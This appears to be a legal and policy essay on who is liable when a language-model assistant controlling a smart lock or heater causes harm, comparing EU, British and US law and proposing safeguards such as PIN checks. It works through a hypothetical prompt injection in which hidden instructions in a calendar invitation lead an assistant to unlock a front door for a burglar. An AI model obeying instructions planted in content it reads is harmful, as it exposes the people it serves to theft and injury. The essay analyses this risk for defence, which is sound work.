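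The US label's online registry could show whether a language model controls the product, who supplies the model and when it last changed. This too is an inference, but anyone can suggest these entries to the FCC until 23 December 2026. The most useful entry for a buyer might be whether the product can unlock a door or turn on a heater without a further check.

### Objections to new requirements

Manufacturers could object to the cost. A temperature limit is mostly a few lines of firmware, but a keypad adds parts to every lock, and a company can't add one to locks already on people's doors. Regulators could apply the rule to new products and let makers of older ones turn off remote unlocking instead. Notifying all business customers should cost model providers little, since some already announce model retirements in advance. Urgent security fixes would need an exception so that providers could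 send the notice afterwards.

Another objection is that detailed rules would hold back the technology, which is a good reason not to write CaMeL, or any other current design, into law. A rule that a misled model must not be able to open the door by itself leaves companies free to change the model every week and to invent a better check. The rule should have a review date, because it might become unnecessary if models become extremely reliable.

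The most serious objection is that users will tire of confirming commands. A household that gives 30 commands a day would face almost 11,000 confirmations a year if the assistant asked about each one, and people would soon approve them without reading. If the assistant asked only about unlocking, twice a day, the total would be 730. Shi and colleagues tested the worst case, a setup that automatically approved every request for wider permissions. The attack rate was 1.0%, so most of the protection came from the rules rather than users' vigilance.

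That result came from an older model facing a fixed set of attacks, and a determined attacker could do better. The result still suggests that a regulator should first require narrow permissions and device limits, and reserve confirmation for a few dangerous actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly blocked requests, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. Those figures would help a regulator notice when a safeguard is so annoying that people turn it off.

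## Who is liable when a model-controlled device causes harm?

Fines for breaking product security law go to the state, so someone whose assistant let a burglar in needs a separate claim for compensation. In the EU, the best basis for that claim will be the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, a company may have to pay for injuries and damaged property even if it was careful, and a device maker can be liable for a language model it only licenses. The directive may not cover stolen property, though. Britain and the US still rely on rules that fit physical goods better than cloud-based models.

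### Does a breach of security law give anyone a claim?

A claim for compensation based directly on Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 would probably fail. English courts allow a claim for breach of a statutory duty only if Parliament intended one. The 2022 Act does not expressly provide for one, whereas the Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives people a claim when a business breaks safety regulations made under it. This contrast suggests that Parliament did not intend to allow claims under the 2022 Act.

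The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue either, although national law might. German law, for instance, lets people sue over the breach of a rule meant to protect them, and a court could decide that some of the Act's requirements are such rules. The Act also amends the directive on representative actions, which lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, according to its full title in the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025). These organisations can obtain compensation only where consumers already have a right to it.

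A breach is more useful as evidence in a product liability case. Under the new directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a burgled householder could rely on this presumption if their lock lacked the access controls that the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

### Software, services and the manufacturer's control

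The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive. Both impose strict liability, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The new directive expressly covers software. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

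Information is not a product under EU product liability law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An assistant's provider might therefore argue that a false reply, such as "the door is locked", is only information. That argument is much weaker for a tool call that unlocks the door, because the software has done more than give information.

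The directive also covers "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The European Union gives the example of a voice-assistant service that lets people control products by speaking. If a related service is within the manufacturer's control, it counts as a component of the product, and the manufacturer is liable for its defects.

A manufacturer "controls" a service here if it connects the service itself or consents to another company doing so, even if it can't change the service. A speaker maker that builds in Alexa+ therefore controls it, although Amazon runs it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the same licensed model does not count as part of the speaker.

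Consent requires more than making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service. Supporting Matter probably doesn't bring every compatible assistant within a lock maker's control. But a court could well find that the maker consented if it wrote and maintained an Alexa add-on and advertised voice control.

### Defects that appear after the sale

The 1985 rules let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. This defence made sense when a customer had damaged a kettle, but it could also protect a manufacturer that replaced a device's safe language model with a less safe one two years after the sale.

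The new directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Being able to send updates counts as control. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue an update, but a manufacturer that could have sent a necessary one may be liable for harm that results from not sending it.

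Liability can outlast security support. The maker of a heater sold in March 2028 might promise security updates until March 2033, but people could bring claims until March 2038, because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. Within that time, the injured person has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The ten years can restart after a substantial modification, but not after a routine update.

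Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied, so a speaker from 2024 could come under the directive if its maker gives it a much more powerful assistant in 2028.

### Which countries are ready?

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which governments have until 9 December 2026 to pass. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws. The law firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

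Germany has since joined the first group. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other countries may have finished during the autumn.

If a country misses the deadline, a householder there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the householder might have a claim against the state for its delay.

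The national laws will also differ slightly. Governments may keep or remove a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for injured people to rely on presumptions in complex cases, though it isn't clear that the directive allows this.

### A planted instruction and a burglary

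Suppose a household in Germany buys a smart lock in 2027 and turns on voice unlocking. A burglar sends a resident a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When she asks her assistant about tomorrow's meetings, it unlocks the front door. The burglar takes jewellery worth €6,000 and breaks a cabinet worth €800. He injures her wrist when she finds him, which costs her €3,000 in treatment and lost pay.

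The burglar is liable for the whole loss, but the police may never find him, and he may have no money. The victim could claim on her home insurance, though some policies cover theft only if there are signs of forced entry, and a door that opened on a valid command shows none. She may therefore seek compensation from the companies that supply the lock and the assistant. If her insurer pays, it may be able to take over her claim against them.

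The directive covers some of her losses but not others:

| Loss | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment and lost pay after the injury | Yes |
| A psychological condition that a doctor recognises | Yes |
| The broken cabinet | Yes; the old €500 threshold for property damage has gone |
| A broken laptop that she uses for work and privately | Yes, but not any data she uses for work |
| Family photos destroyed with the laptop | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge |
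| The stolen jewellery | Doubtful |
| The lock itself | No |
| Loss of privacy because the burglar read her letters | No, though other laws may help |

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The €6,000 for the jewellery is doubtful because the directive covers only "damage to, or destruction of" property, and a stolen ring is usually intact. On that reading, she could recover only €3,800 of her €9,800. She could argue that the ring is as lost to her as if the burglar had crushed it, and it would be odd if she could claim for a vase he broke but not for one he stole. But the directive's list of losses is closed and excludes pure economic loss, so the narrow reading seems more likely.

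### Whom could she sue?

| Arrangement | Most likely defendant | Other possible defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own model | The lock maker, which also built the model | Usually nobody else in the EU |
| Licensed model | The lock maker, even though it can't change the model | The model's supplier, as maker of a defective component |
| Cross-brand assistant | The company that sells the assistant | The lock maker, if it consented to the connection or the lock itself is unsafe; an outside developer of the model |
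| User-connected model | The chatbot company | The lock maker, if the lock itself is unsafe; the seller of a ready-made hub |

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person harmed can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stores and dispatches the product. A shop becomes liable only if it can't name a responsible business in the EU within a month of her request.

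When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This helps the injured person, but it may hurt a small lock maker whose contract limits what it can recover from a large model supplier. The directive expressly protects agreements in which a manufacturer waives its right to recover money from a small software company whose software it uses. Otherwise, what a company can recover depends on national law and the contract.

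The supplier of a licensed model can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the lock's design or the lock maker's instructions. It might argue that no model resists planted text perfectly and that the lock maker chose to let the model open a door without another check. That argument would also strengthen the claimant's case against the lock maker.

### What she has to prove

A claimant must show that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court considers factors such as the product's foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements, and the effects of other products likely to be connected to it.

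Locks raise an additional difficulty because the court must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as with the smoke alarm in the preamble's example. The lock maker could reply that its product worked perfectly because it opened only on a valid command. That defense may be enough if the maker had no part in connecting the assistant, but it is much less convincing if the maker advertised voice unlocking and didn't require a PIN.

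Most of the evidence is on the companies' servers. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs of what the assistant read before it sent the command, and to present it in a form she can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The order may not help if the company never kept the logs, but the court would also presume a defect if the law required the product to be able to record the missing information.

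Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure of evidence. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The preamble mentions the inner workings of an AI system as a possible source of such difficulty. The claimant wouldn't have to explain those workings to show that they make proof difficult. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example with logs showing that another resident unlocked the door.

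### Does the burglar's crime let the companies off?

The companies can't reduce their liability merely because a criminal contributed to the damage. The preamble specifically mentions a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The claimant still has to prove that the defect contributed to the harm, which is fairly easy when the person who planted the text also came through the door. It would be harder if a prankster unlocked the door and an unrelated thief happened to try the handle that evening.

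An injured user's own fault can reduce her compensation. Ignoring an update that would have prevented the attack might count as fault, but turning on an advertised feature shouldn't by itself.

The companies could also use the defence for undiscoverable defects where national law allows it, but it probably wouldn't work because researchers demonstrated the calendar attack in 2025. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available, even if nobody knew how to remove it.

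A company's better argument is that the public can't expect a model to resist every attack, because no current model does. The release of a more resistant model doesn't in itself make an older one defective. However, the public can reasonably expect a front door to stay shut when a model fails, so liability could rest on the company's failure to add a PIN check rather than on the model's weakness.

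### If the householder connected the model

Suppose she used Home Assistant to link a general chatbot to a lock that its maker had never advertised for voice control. The lock maker didn't consent to the connection, so it isn't liable for the chatbot as a component. She could still argue that the lock itself was unsafe because its maker should have expected people to connect such software, but that case is weaker.

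The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover the free version of Home Assistant. If she had bought a hub with Home Assistant installed, the hub's seller would be liable for defects in the software, but the foundation that publishes it would not.

The remaining possible defendant is the chatbot company. Its cloud service is software and therefore a product, even though the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a model that Home Assistant calls directly over the internet. The company would point out that she chose the permissions and that it knew nothing about her door. She could reply that the company sells a model designed to operate other software, so controlling household devices is a foreseeable use. The outcome is uncertain, and a court might reduce her compensation if she had ignored a clear warning or removed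 a confirmation step.

If a homeowner runs a free open-weight model on her own computer and it unlocks her door for a burglar, she may have no one to sue except the burglar and perhaps the lock maker. She could argue that the model's release was commercial if its developer supplied it as part of a wider business, but courts have not yet decided how the exemption for non-commercial free software applies to such releases.

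### If the model merely misheard

Suppose instead that there was no invitation. The resident said "lock the front door", the assistant interpreted this as "unlock", and a burglar found the door unlocked.

This is probably not a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, but product liability doesn't require one. She can argue that a lock that opens when its owner asks it to close has obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use. If the court agrees, it must presume a defect, as it would if a glass bottle exploded in someone's hand. The preamble also states that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

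The provider might respond that speech recognition always makes some mistakes and that the public knows this. That seems a fair answer when a mistake turns on a lamp, but a door needs more protection because such mistakes are predictable. The provider's case is stronger if her request was ambiguous, such as "do the door", and stronger still if her phone showed that the door was unlocked and she went to bed anyway.

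A case would be simpler if the assistant misheard a request and a heater then started a fire. The damaged kitchen would clearly count as a loss, and the court wouldn't have to consider a burglar's role.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

To get compensation for the jewellery, she may have to bring an ordinary claim under national law that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive on adapting non-contractual civil*. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that it had cited "no foreseeable agreement" among governments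 that February.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens argued that AI companies should be held responsible for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

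Kokalari's argument doesn't help this householder much, because the AI Act sets few requirements for ordinary door locks and doesn't provide compensation for a burglary. The new Product Liability Directive does weaken the case for a second law, since it already deals with evidence and complex AI. The main remaining gaps are losses the Directive doesn't list and businesses that use AI without making or selling it.

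### Britain's 1987 law

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old EU directive, imposes strict liability for defective "goods", including their components. Software installed on a speaker probably counts as part of the speaker, but a model in a data centre is harder to describe as goods. A householder could argue that the speaker is defective because it depends on an unsafe model. But if the provider replaced the model after the sale, the manufacturer could respond that the defect didn't exist when it supplied the speaker. The new EU directive largely removes that defence.

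The British Act is broader in one respect, because it covers "loss of or damage to" property, which seems to include theft. It excludes property claims of £275 or less and claims for property that isn't mainly for private use.

A householder can also sue for negligence. English law usually doesn't hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, but there are exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was the very risk he should have guarded against. An assistant that unlocks a door creates a similar risk, but the case may not carry over, because the decorator had a contract with the householder and was alone in the house. A householder suing the assistant's provider would also have to prove that it had been careless,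 without the help of the presumptions in the new EU rules.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Households there could therefore soon have stronger claims than households in England.

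### Is AI software a product in the United States?

US product liability is mostly state law. People typically sue over a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. For a design claim, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A lock that required a PIN would be strong evidence of such an alternative, because PINs are cheap to add and already familiar.

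Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. The claimant's son had been killed, allegedly by a man released after a judge used the algorithm. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under state law, partly because it was not a tangible object.

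In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point. The judge's reasoning would fit the burglary, because the complaint is about what the assistant could do rather than what it said. A householder could also avoid arguing over whether the assistant is a product by suing over the lock, which plainly is one.

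Many courts allow a claim against the company over a burglar's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A householder generally must have suffered actual harm to sue. Federal courts in California dismissed *Cahen v. Toyota*, in which drivers argued that hackers could take control of their cars, because the risk was too speculative.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The federal bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

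### Terms that disclaim responsibility

Terms for smart-home services commonly state that the service comes "as is", may fail and isn't suitable for emergencies. Similar terms are appearing for AI agents in other fields. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company can't use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A warning in the manual doesn't make an otherwise defective lock safe. Claims outside the directive, such as one for the jewellery, have less protection. A term excluding them may still be invalid under EU consumer law if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the company and the consumer.

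British law is similar. A company can't exclude liability under the 1987 Act, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. Other exclusions must be fair. The 2015 Act also gives the buyer rights against the shop if the lock is not of satisfactory quality, and the shop can't remove those rights in its terms. Suing the shop may be a good way to claim for stolen property, because the buyer doesn't have to prove negligence. But a guest whose laptop was stolen would usually have no contract with the shop.

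US companies have more freedom to limit their liability by contract. They can often disclaim implied promises about quality, although some states restrict this, as does federal law when a product has a written warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a term excluding compensation for injuries caused by consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but there is no such presumption for purely commercial losses.

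Arbitration clauses, which require customers to take disputes to a private tribunal, can matter as much as the disclaimers. Many also ban group claims, so for a householder with a $900 loss, pursuing a claim may not be worth the cost. But these clauses can be expensive for companies too. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after lawyers filed more than 75,000 individual arbitration demands for Echo users.
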